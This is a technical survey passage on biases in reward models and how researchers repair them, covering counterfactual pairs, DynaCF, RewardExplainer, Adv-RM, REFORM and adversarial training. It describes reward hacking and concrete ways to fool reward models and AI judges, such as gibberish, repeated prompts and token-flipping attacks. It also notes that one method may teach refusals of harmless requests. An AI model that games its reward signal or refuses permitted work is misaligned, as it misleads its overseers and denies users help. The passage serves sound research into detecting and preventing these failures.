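A good answer may fit the prompt worse than a bad one, as when a refusal of a harmful request is compared with a compliant answer. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount. They also warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

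## Augmentation against named biases: length, flattery, jargon and vagueness

Augmentation that doesn't target specific spurious features may do little to reduce even a well-known bias. RRM, for instance, brought only a small improvement on items where the correct answer was shorter. Another approach is to pick one known bias, measure it, add training pairs that contradict it, and measure it again.

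The best argument for targeting named biases is that a few familiar ones persist. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the best at the time, and found problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these biases. Progress on these three doesn't require a complete list of spurious features. Measuring a bias directly also shows whether a repair worked. The repair can take little data, since one team fine-tuned finished reward models on 500 to 1,000 pairs per bias, whereas Crome added about 150,000 pairs.

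### Counterfactual edits in text classification

The idea comes from work on text classifiers, which also pick up spurious features. A classifier trained on film reviews might learn that reviews of horror films are mostly negative, and then mark down any review that mentions horror. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,440 reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. These edits leave the genre unchanged, so in the combined data each genre appears equally often with positive and negative labels.

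A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of the original test reviews and 92.0% of the rewritten ones.

Later results were mixed, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Its main example is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence can turn agreement into contradiction. If every edit changes the verb, a model can succeed by using only verbs, and it will then miss a contradiction that comes from changing "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He show that, in a simple linear model, a genuine feature the editors never change looks exactly like a spurious one. Under their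 assumptions, augmentation makes the model worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

Their experiments fit this account. A model trained on edits that insert words got 55.0% of the negation edits right, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The edits also strengthened an existing bias. Most sentences containing a negation word were already contradictions, and the share was even higher in the edited data. On test items where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

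Narrow coverage matters less when the aim is to remove one specific bias. But the second failure carries over to reward models, because a feature that the edits always pair with the same label becomes a cue itself.

### Double rewriting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies five biases in reward models: length, structure (lists where prose would do), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). Measuring each one requires pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. A language model can rewrite an answer to be longer or more flattering, but it tends to tidy up the text as well. If the reward model scores the rewrite higher, the reason could be the flattery or the corrected typos.

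Their solution comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites every answer twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it from that rewrite. *RATE* then compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original.

Suppose an answer's score is $A(w) + B(u)$, where $w$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $u$ stands for everything else that rewriting may change. The original has $w = 0$ and $u = u_0$. The first rewrite has $w = 1$ and $u = u_1$, and the second has $w = 0$ and $u = u_2$. The two possible comparisons give

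$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{original} = A(1) - A(0) + B(u_1) - B(u_0)$$

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{second rewrite} = A(1) - A(0) + B(u_1) - B(u_2)$$

In the first comparison, the effect of the tidying remains. In the second, it averages out to zero as long as the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors almost every time, whichever way it is rewriting, so both versions contain few.

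The method needs both of this derivation's assumptions, that the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first is doubtful for length, since a request for a longer answer invites new information and a request for a shorter one may remove some. In their published instructions, Bharadwaj and colleagues also print the instruction for removing flattery under the heading for removing structure. This may be a misprint, but if they used that instruction to remove structure, their structure pairs did not isolate structure.

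### Skew and miscalibration

The four reward models in the study all learned from the same public collection of preference pairs, Skywork. For each bias, the test set has 100 questions with a biased and a plain answer to each. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward model's score for the biased answer minus its score for the plain one. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of three human judges preferred the biased answer and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

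$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers the biased answer. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree, and despite its name it doesn't involve predicted probabilities. The target for skew is the rate at which humans prefer the biased answer, because a list or a technical term is sometimes an improvement. But a model can match that rate and still disagree with people on every pair. If people prefer the structured answer in one half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50%.

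The human majority is an imperfect standard, particularly for structure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators have strong biases towards lists, bold text and emoji. A reward model with low miscalibration on structure may therefore share these biases.

On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The training data explains some of this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was a list, the list was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance compared with the reward models' preference for jargon on the test pairs.

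### Writing the bias into the rejected answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues build training pairs from Skywork pairs in which neither answer shows the bias. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add the bias, for example by filling it with jargon. The reward model then trains to prefer the original chosen answer over the rewritten one. The label is probably still correct, since the rejected answer was already the worse one.

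In pairs like these, however, the feature appears only in the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer leads by two points on quality and the reward model adds $c$ points for the feature. The loss is $-\log\sigma(2 - c)$, which is 0.31 for $c = 1$, 0.13 for $c = 0$ and 0.05 for $c = -1$. Training therefore lowers $c$, and nothing in this loss stops it at zero. A tie pair would instead pull $c$ to zero.

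For structure and jargon, the team mixed 750 of the new pairs with 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. They sampled these examples so that each feature occurred about as often as in the original training data. The team said it did this to limit the shift away from ordinary data. The better answer in such examples is sometimes a list, which works against a blanket penalty on lists. For the other three biases, the reward models trained on new pairs alone, with 1,000 for length, 1,000 for vagueness and 500 for sycophancy.

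The double rewriting also applies only to the test pairs. In the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer once and left the chosen answer unchanged, so any traces of its editing appear only in the rejected answer. A reward model could learn to penalise those traces along with the bias.

### Overcorrection

After fine-tuning, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The average RewardBench score barely changed.

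Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these rises to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from human judgement.

The last two columns of the table provide a check, calculated from the published miscalibration and skew figures. Let $u$ be the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the biased answer and people prefer the plain one, and let $v$ be the share in which these preferences are reversed. Miscalibration is $u + v$, and the model's skew minus the human skew is $u - v$. Because the human judgements are the same before and after fine-tuning, the change in $u$ is half the sum of the changes in miscalibration and the model's skew, and the change in $v$ is half their difference. All figures are in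 percentage points.

| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Biased answer wrongly preferred | Biased answer wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −2.7 | +7.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −21.4 | +4.4 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −26.3 | +3.6 |

The explanation holds up but is incomplete. Wrong rejections rose for all five biases, including the three where the repair helped overall. The repair helped with jargon and vagueness because the reward models started with many wrong preferences that it could correct. The number of wrong preferences a model starts with therefore determines whether the repair does more good than harm, while the new errors probably come from the one-sided pairs. Wrong rejections rose most for structure even though a quarter of its training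 set was ordinary chat data, which was apparently too little to prevent the rise.

Sycophancy looks like a different kind of problem. Before the repair, the models did not prefer agreeable answers too often overall, but they disagreed with people on four pairs in ten, so they were misjudging which agreeable answers were good. Lowering the score of every agreeable answer can't fix that. The repair added nearly three wrong rejections for each wrong preference it removed.

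*One Bias After Another* describes a different kind of fix, which removes a direction associated with agreement from a reward model's internal representation. The results were similarly mixed. In one model, the fix reduced how often the model abandoned a correct judgement to side with the user on one set of questions, from 50.0% to 36.2%, but increased it on another, from 75.6% to 88.7%.

The figures for individual biases are not very precise, because each bias has only 85 to 98 usable pairs. The 95% intervals for the change in miscalibration run from −5.4 to 14.9 points for structure, from −11.0 to 18.7 for sycophancy and from −17.8 to 11.0 for length. All three include zero, so the rises for structure and sycophancy and the fall for length could be due to chance. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after as independent samples although both come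 from the same pairs. Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clear, and they account for the entire fall in the average. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three biases.

The team also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness, so correcting one of these biases did not prevent correcting the others. The experiment left out structure and sycophancy, the two biases that the method had corrected poorly.

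### Varying length and content separately

Researchers have been trying to fix length bias for longer than the other biases. The simple remedy is to balance the dataset so that the chosen answer is the shorter one as often as the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried this, and on one dataset length and score remained strongly correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a result in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. It also warns that fixing length bias may make a reward model rely on sycophancy or a confident tone instead.

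Length bias is hard to correct partly because longer answers usually do contain more content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, therefore create pairs of answers that differ in either length or content, but not both. They sort answers into five length classes and have GPT-4o-mini make two kinds of edit. Content-fixed edits change an answer's length but not its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed edits change the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting a false one, but keep the answer in the same length class.

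The first kind of edit is used to diagnose length bias. When the reward model prefers a long answer $A$ to a shorter answer $B$, the edit produces $A'$, which has the content of $A$ at the length of $B$. If the model prefers $B$ to $A'$, length alone has flipped its preference. Kim and colleagues generate several variants of both answers and call a pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%) were biased. They had selected pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, so the figure doesn't measure how common length bias is in preference data generally.

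For each biased pair, they add $B$ as the chosen answer against $A'$. They also add $A$ as the chosen answer against a version of equal length with worse content. This produces 412,286 training pairs, hundreds of times as many as in the study of five biases.

The labels on the first kind of pair may be unreliable. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of a content score and a length score. A flip then means that $B$ has a higher content score than $A$. The new label therefore reflects only the model's content score, and it replaces the human label, which favoured $A$. This is an improvement only if the content score is accurate, and these were weak models with 3 billion parameters.

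The main test uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred an answer at least two length classes shorter than the other. The original reward model ranked 24.9% of them correctly, and the repaired one 49.3%. The repair thus removed a strong preference for length, but the model showed no measurable improvement over guessing (50%) on these pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench also stayed close to chance, rising from 48.6% to 50.6%. Full fine-tuning was necessary, because LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small number of added weights, left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 24.8%.

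Even so, a policy trained against the repaired model did much better than one trained against the original. Its answers were about half as long (1,118 versus 2,048 on average), and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37.2% instead of 19.0%.

### DynaCF: counterfactuals as probes

If one-sided training pairs cause overcorrection, one way to avoid it is to keep the counterfactuals out of the preference labels. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them only to identify which existing pairs encourage a reward model to rely on surface features, and reduces the influence of those pairs.

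Fixed rules, without a language model, produce up to six edited versions of each chosen answer. They strip Markdown, cut repetition, shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected one, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. Edits to maths and code must keep every number. The rejected answer stays the same.

Let $m$ be the reward model's margin on a pair, meaning the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $m_k$ be the margin with the $k$-th edited version of the chosen answer. With $K$ edited versions, the pair's sensitivity and its weight in training are

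$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m_k < 0] \qquad\qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

The second term of $s$ is a penalty, set by $\mu$, for edits that make the rejected answer win. The weight $w$ then multiplies the pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the only edit removes the formatting and lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.6, $s$ is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its normal weight. If the margin drops to −0.2, $s$ is at least 1.2 and the pair keeps the minimum of 10%.

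The formula uses the absolute change in the margin, so a drop from 10 to 9 also reduces a pair's weight to the minimum, even though the preference is not close to reversing. This probably matters little, because the loss on such a pair is already close to zero.

A reward model's biases change during training, so DynaCF recalculates the weights throughout, after using ordinary weights for the first 5% of steps. On RM-Bench, a reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 73.1% with DynaCF and 69.0% with ordinary training, but only 66.4% with weights calculated once before training.

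Accuracy on the hard comparisons, in which the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the easy ones hardly changed (91.3% to 91.1%). With the larger Qwen3-8B, hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% and easy accuracy again stayed level. The stable easy accuracy suggests that the method did not overcorrect. But much of the bias remains, since a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds of comparison.

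Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried adding training pairs in which the edited chosen answer should still beat the rejected one. The RM-Bench score fell from 73.1% to 72.6% when these pairs had a small weight and to 71.8% when they had a larger one. This is only limited evidence against augmentation, because the drops are small, both scores are still well above that of ordinary training, and the added pairs differ in kind from those with a bias added to the rejected answer.

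### RewardExplainer: finding the bias first

All of these repairs start from biases that people have already noticed. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases. It trains a language model, the explainer, to describe in plain words what a reward model may be favouring when it ranks two answers, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". The explainer sees both answers and the ranking.

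Many such statements sound plausible but are wrong, so another language model tests each one by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The statement passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Statements that pass become preferred examples in a further round of training for the explainer. For one reward model, this training raised the share of statements that passed from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

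To find biases, He and colleagues run the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They keep a statement only if it passes the test and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six biases, including padding, repeating the user's details, adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges and using an assertive tone. A list drawn up in advance might well have included padding, but is unlikely to have included both assertiveness and uncertainty ranges. It is debatable whether adding uncertainty ranges is a bias, however, because a well-founded range makes an answer better.

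From there the method resembles the study of five biases. GPT-4o writes each bias into rejected answers, and a second GPT-4o call checks that the chosen answer is still better and free of the bias. About a quarter of the attempted pairs for RM-Mistral-7B passed the filters. Filtering left 528 to 811 targeted pairs for each of the three reward models, which the team mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

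They also trained each reward model on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary, a comparison that the study of five biases lacks. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that measure susceptibility to superficial features.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
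| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The targeted pairs helped every time, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data alone accounted for 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain for the first two models came from the targeted pairs. The third model, which started out the strongest, gained very little from either kind of data.

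The targeted pairs made a clearer difference for sycophancy, one of RewardHackBench's categories. Ordinary data lowered all three models' sycophancy scores. RM-Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 77.6% to 72.4% with ordinary data but reached 78.6% with targeted pairs. This is a better result for sycophancy than the study of five biases obtained, but the two are hard to compare because He and colleagues do not report how often their repaired models reject an agreeable answer that people would rightly prefer.

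## Training on exploits found by an adversary

RewardExplainer can find biases that nobody had listed, but it searches a fixed set of ordinary answers, and a policy in training soon writes answers unlike those. Adversarial methods instead optimise an answer generator against the reward model, then train the reward model on the exploits the generator finds.

### The case for searching

Any reward model misjudges a vast number of possible answers, but most of these mistakes are harmless because no policy will ever write those answers. The mistakes that matter are on answers with very high scores, and which answers these are depends on the particular network. A list of suspected biases would miss many of them, whereas a search guided by the reward model's own scores covers the kinds of answers that a policy trained on those scores will move toward. For example, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*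 (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers written by GPT-5. The same model gives random gibberish low scores, so a check with random gibberish would have missed the problem.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed building such a search into training. A learning system, they observed, has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is usually fixed and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly and a human would rate low. They did not build one, and Bukharin and colleagues point out that relying on human labels in this way would be expensive.

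Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a better reward model could in principle solve the problem, but that whether it would in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions. They noted that exploitation is limited because an agent acting in an environment cannot give the reward model arbitrary inputs. This limit hardly applies to a language model, because the text it writes is the reward model's input.

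### How Adv-RM finds exploits

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An adversary, which starts out as an ordinary instruction-tuned language model, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores low. Its reward is

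$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12. $C$ is a penalty for answers that the target scores below the threshold. The paper's appendix sets $C$ to −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the intended value is presumably 25.

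Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, $C$ is 25 and the threshold for some prompt is 0.2. Four invented answers would then earn the following rewards.

| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 |
| Good answer that the target overrates | 4.0 | 1.0 | −6 |
| Poor answer that both models recognise as poor | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26 |

The last two rows show why the formula needs a large $\lambda$ and a threshold. With $\lambda = 1$, the overrated good answer would score 3, the same as the exploit, so the adversary could succeed by finding answers that all the models rate as good but some rate higher than others. Without the threshold, the poor answer in the last row would score 19, almost as much as the exploit, even though no model rates it highly. When Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, the attack's success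 rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

A filter then selects from the answers the adversary wrote during training. An answer passes if it scores above the threshold and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If ordinary answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 9, the exploit in the table has a z-score of 21/9, or 2.3, and passes. If its $R_2$ were -1.5, its z-score would be 1.8 and it would fail. Without the filter, the success rate fell to 73.3%.

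Because $\lambda$ is so large, which answers the filter keeps depends mostly on the second model's score. In effect, the filter keeps answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores about two standard deviations below average.

Each surviving exploit becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair. The chosen answer is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, from the language model that the adversary was trained from. Its score on the target must be above average, to exclude weak answers, but below the exploit's, so the target ranks every added pair wrongly. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it in turn.

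These pairs are as one-sided as those in the study of five biases, but overcorrecting for a feature such as gibberish is less of a worry because hardly any prompt calls for it.

### Disagreement as a label

Nobody has to read the exploits before they enter the training data, so their labels depend on the second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether this is reasonable in an artificial setting like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and two smaller reward models were trained on its labels, differing only in the random seed that set the order of their data. The correlation between the smaller models' disagreement and true quality was −0.70 on the adversary's answers, compared with −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement carried almost no information about quality.

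A plausible explanation is that the models differ only slightly on ordinary answers, where either may be wrong. The adversary looks for answers that one model scores high and the other very low, so at least one model must be badly mistaken. Such answers are usually far from normal text, and most abnormal text is poor, so the low score is more likely to be right. It can still be wrong, because a correlation of −0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in quality, and some of the adversary's finds could be decent answers that the second model underrates.

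The second model does not need to be better than the target, since in this setting neither was better than the other. In the attacks on finished reward models, however, the second model was a leading reward model or one developed in-house. Training on pairs from those attacks would partly teach one reward model to copy another's judgements.

Separate experiments support using disagreement between reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but in the summarising and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer from the same 16 more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models.

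The method's weakness is that two models can share an error. If both overrate an answer, the adversary gets no reward for finding it, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models did not stop policies from writing overlong summaries or overusing stock answer formats, because all the models had similar faults. Models from the same pretraining run were especially likely to overrate answers the others rated highly, and the two small models in the artificial setting came from the same run.

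*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of a system's reward functions at once. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), for example, a policy trained on the combined verdict of several evaluator models earned increasing reward while its accuracy on school maths problems fell.

Adv-RM is therefore least likely to find the biases that most reward models share, such as a preference for length. These biases are also the easiest to identify in advance, so targeted counterfactual pairs could address much of what the adversary misses.

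### How often the attack succeeds

An attack succeeds if the target ranks one answer above another and a more trustworthy judge ranks them the other way. In the artificial setting, where the larger model is the judge, Bukharin and colleagues also used a stricter test, because two similar answers can swap order by chance. The target had to score its preferred answer above the average for ordinary answers, and the judge had to score that same answer more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

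On held-out prompts, Adv-RM passed the strict test every time, while three other methods never did. Those methods were rewriting answers in styles such as biblical prose, substituting synonyms and keeping the versions that raised the score most, and using an answer written for a different prompt, which is how RRM builds its pairs. This is good evidence that guessing at a reward model's errors misses some that a search can find.

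It is weaker evidence that an ordinary policy would exploit the same errors. The team trained a policy against the target alone for three times the optimal training time, and only 1.3% of its answers passed the strict test. They were often good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's adversary gets most of its reward from the second model's low scores, so it learns to produce much worse text than a policy that only maximises the target's score. An ordinary policy might find such text only after longer training, or never. Even so, the team found that training on these exploits delayed reward hacking by ordinary policies.

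A more realistic test used three finished reward models, all near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four people and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged the results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each judge counted as successful.

| Reward model attacked | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
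| | Over-optimised policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| | Over-optimised policy | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| | Over-optimised policy | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Adv-RM did best under every judge, but its success rate for the 70B model ranged from 24% to 83% depending on the judge. The standard errors, about four points for Llama 405B and five for people, are far too small to explain the gap. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may also fool language models used as judges. This seems likely here, because the exploits they describe for this model are long answers with gibberish in the middle. Llama 405B also belongs to the same family as the reward model and may miss some of the same flaws. The scoring rule could also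 contribute, because a language model counted as preferring an answer only if it chose that answer in both orders of presentation.

DeepSeek-R1 differed from people in the opposite direction on synonym attacks against the Skywork model, counting 56% as successful where people counted 20%. A single success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and it is safer to compare attacks scored by the same judge.

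Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and the 340B model gave them to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues report some weak transfer of exploits involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

Differences like these are a good reason to search each reward model separately, but part of this result comes from the method. The attacks on the other two models used the 70B model as the second model, so the adversary was rewarded for answers that the 70B model scored low. Exploits found that way were unlikely to get high scores from it.

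The attack no longer worked after two rounds of retraining, which took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. A reward model can therefore learn to resist a particular kind of search, but another kind may still find exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) retrained a reward model on about 15,000 pairs built from exploits that a policy had found. A new policy hacked the retrained model again, mostly in different ways.

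### REFORM: labels from the generator

Labels can also come from a generator whose answers are of roughly known quality, rather than from a second reward model. REFORM, described in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model under test to steer such a generator towards answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

To find good answers with low scores, the method starts with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each position in the answer, this policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them added, and the method picks the token with the lowest score:

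$$y_i = \arg\min_{v \,\in\, \text{top 5}} r(x,\; y_{<i}\,v)$$

An additional term, omitted here, favours likely tokens and is meant to keep the text fluent. Because only tokens to which the policy assigns high probability are candidates, the answer should stay good even as its reward score falls. Reward models learn from finished answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only approximate. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because the exact calculation would be intractable.

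To find poor answers with high scores, they train a second policy on the same data with the labels reversed, and pick the highest-scoring token at each step. They keep a good generated answer only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a poor one only if it scores above the original chosen answer. They add the corrected pairs to the training data and train a new reward model on all of it from scratch.

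The method applies this only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, based on earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. This influence is surprising because a low-loss pair has almost no gradient by the end of training, though it may have mattered earlier. These pairs are also useful because the reward model scores their two original answers far apart, so an answer that still reverses the ranking reveals a serious error.

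Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models based on Mistral 7B. They compared it with two simpler ways to produce counterfactuals, random rewrites and rewrites that target a named attribute, neither of which uses the reward model. REFORM was clearly better at finding good answers that the reward model scored too low. The simpler methods also worked for finding poor answers with high scores, and REFORM did not always find one. It found more of these poor answers when the policy could propose ten or more tokens instead of five, but the text became less readable.

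This weakens the case for searching, because a policy exploits poor answers with high scores, and here guesswork found those too. Underrated good answers instead steer a policy away from things it should write, and a search for high scores would never find them.

The labels are less certain than the method implies. One published example uses a question about what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The original rejected answer suggests dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins, with a warning about a possible allergic reaction. REFORM generated a rambling, misspelt refusal, which the reward model scored at −3.6, compared with 0.7 for the rejected answer. The resulting pair trains the reward model to prefer the refusal. That may be right if harmlessness is the only criterion, but enough pairs like it could train a reward model to favour refusing harmless requests. The automatic check on generated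 answers measures only harmfulness, so it would not detect this problem.

It also trains the reward model to tolerate garbled text, which is nearly the opposite of what Adv-RM does. To the objection that a policy might then start writing such text, Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a reward model should judge preferences regardless of an answer's surface form, and that the KL penalty and the starting policy should keep the writing fluent. The reward model's safety therefore depends on how close the policy stays to its starting point.

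They then tested the retrained models on pairs altered with added verbosity, misspelt harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they did for the original reward models, although capitals reduced it slightly more. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test examples, so either drop could be due to chance.

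The reward model had to be trained from scratch on the combined data. Fine-tuning the finished model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

### Whether protection carries over between attacks

An incomplete search for exploits would matter less if training on one kind of exploit protected against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether it does in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query.

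They used four attacks on reward models:

- Typing errors: inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words.
- HotFlip: using the reward model's gradients to choose token replacements that raise the score.
- Plausible word swaps: using a separate language model to propose replacements that fit the context.
- Sentence injection: inserting an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer.

The first three attacks edit a rejected answer until it scores higher than the chosen one. The search runs for up to 512 steps, and at each step it tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16. Sentence injection succeeds if the extra sentence raises the score at all.

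Training uses much weaker versions of these attacks, with a single edit to each answer. The edited copy $\tilde{y}$ should not score higher than the original, so the loss gains the term

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the original scores 1.0 and the copy 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the copy scores 0.2, there is no penalty. The paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues would apply to both differences. The one-sided version lets the reward model lower scores for typing errors, and it doesn't require anyone to label how much worse the edited copy is.

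Tamber and colleagues trained reward models in this way against typing errors, HotFlip and injected sentences. They also tried a paraphrase penalty and PGD (projected gradient descent), which shifts the numerical representation of each token slightly in the direction that increases the loss. A combined version used everything except paraphrases. The table gives the success rate of each attack on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

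| Trained against | Typing errors | HotFlip | Plausible swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
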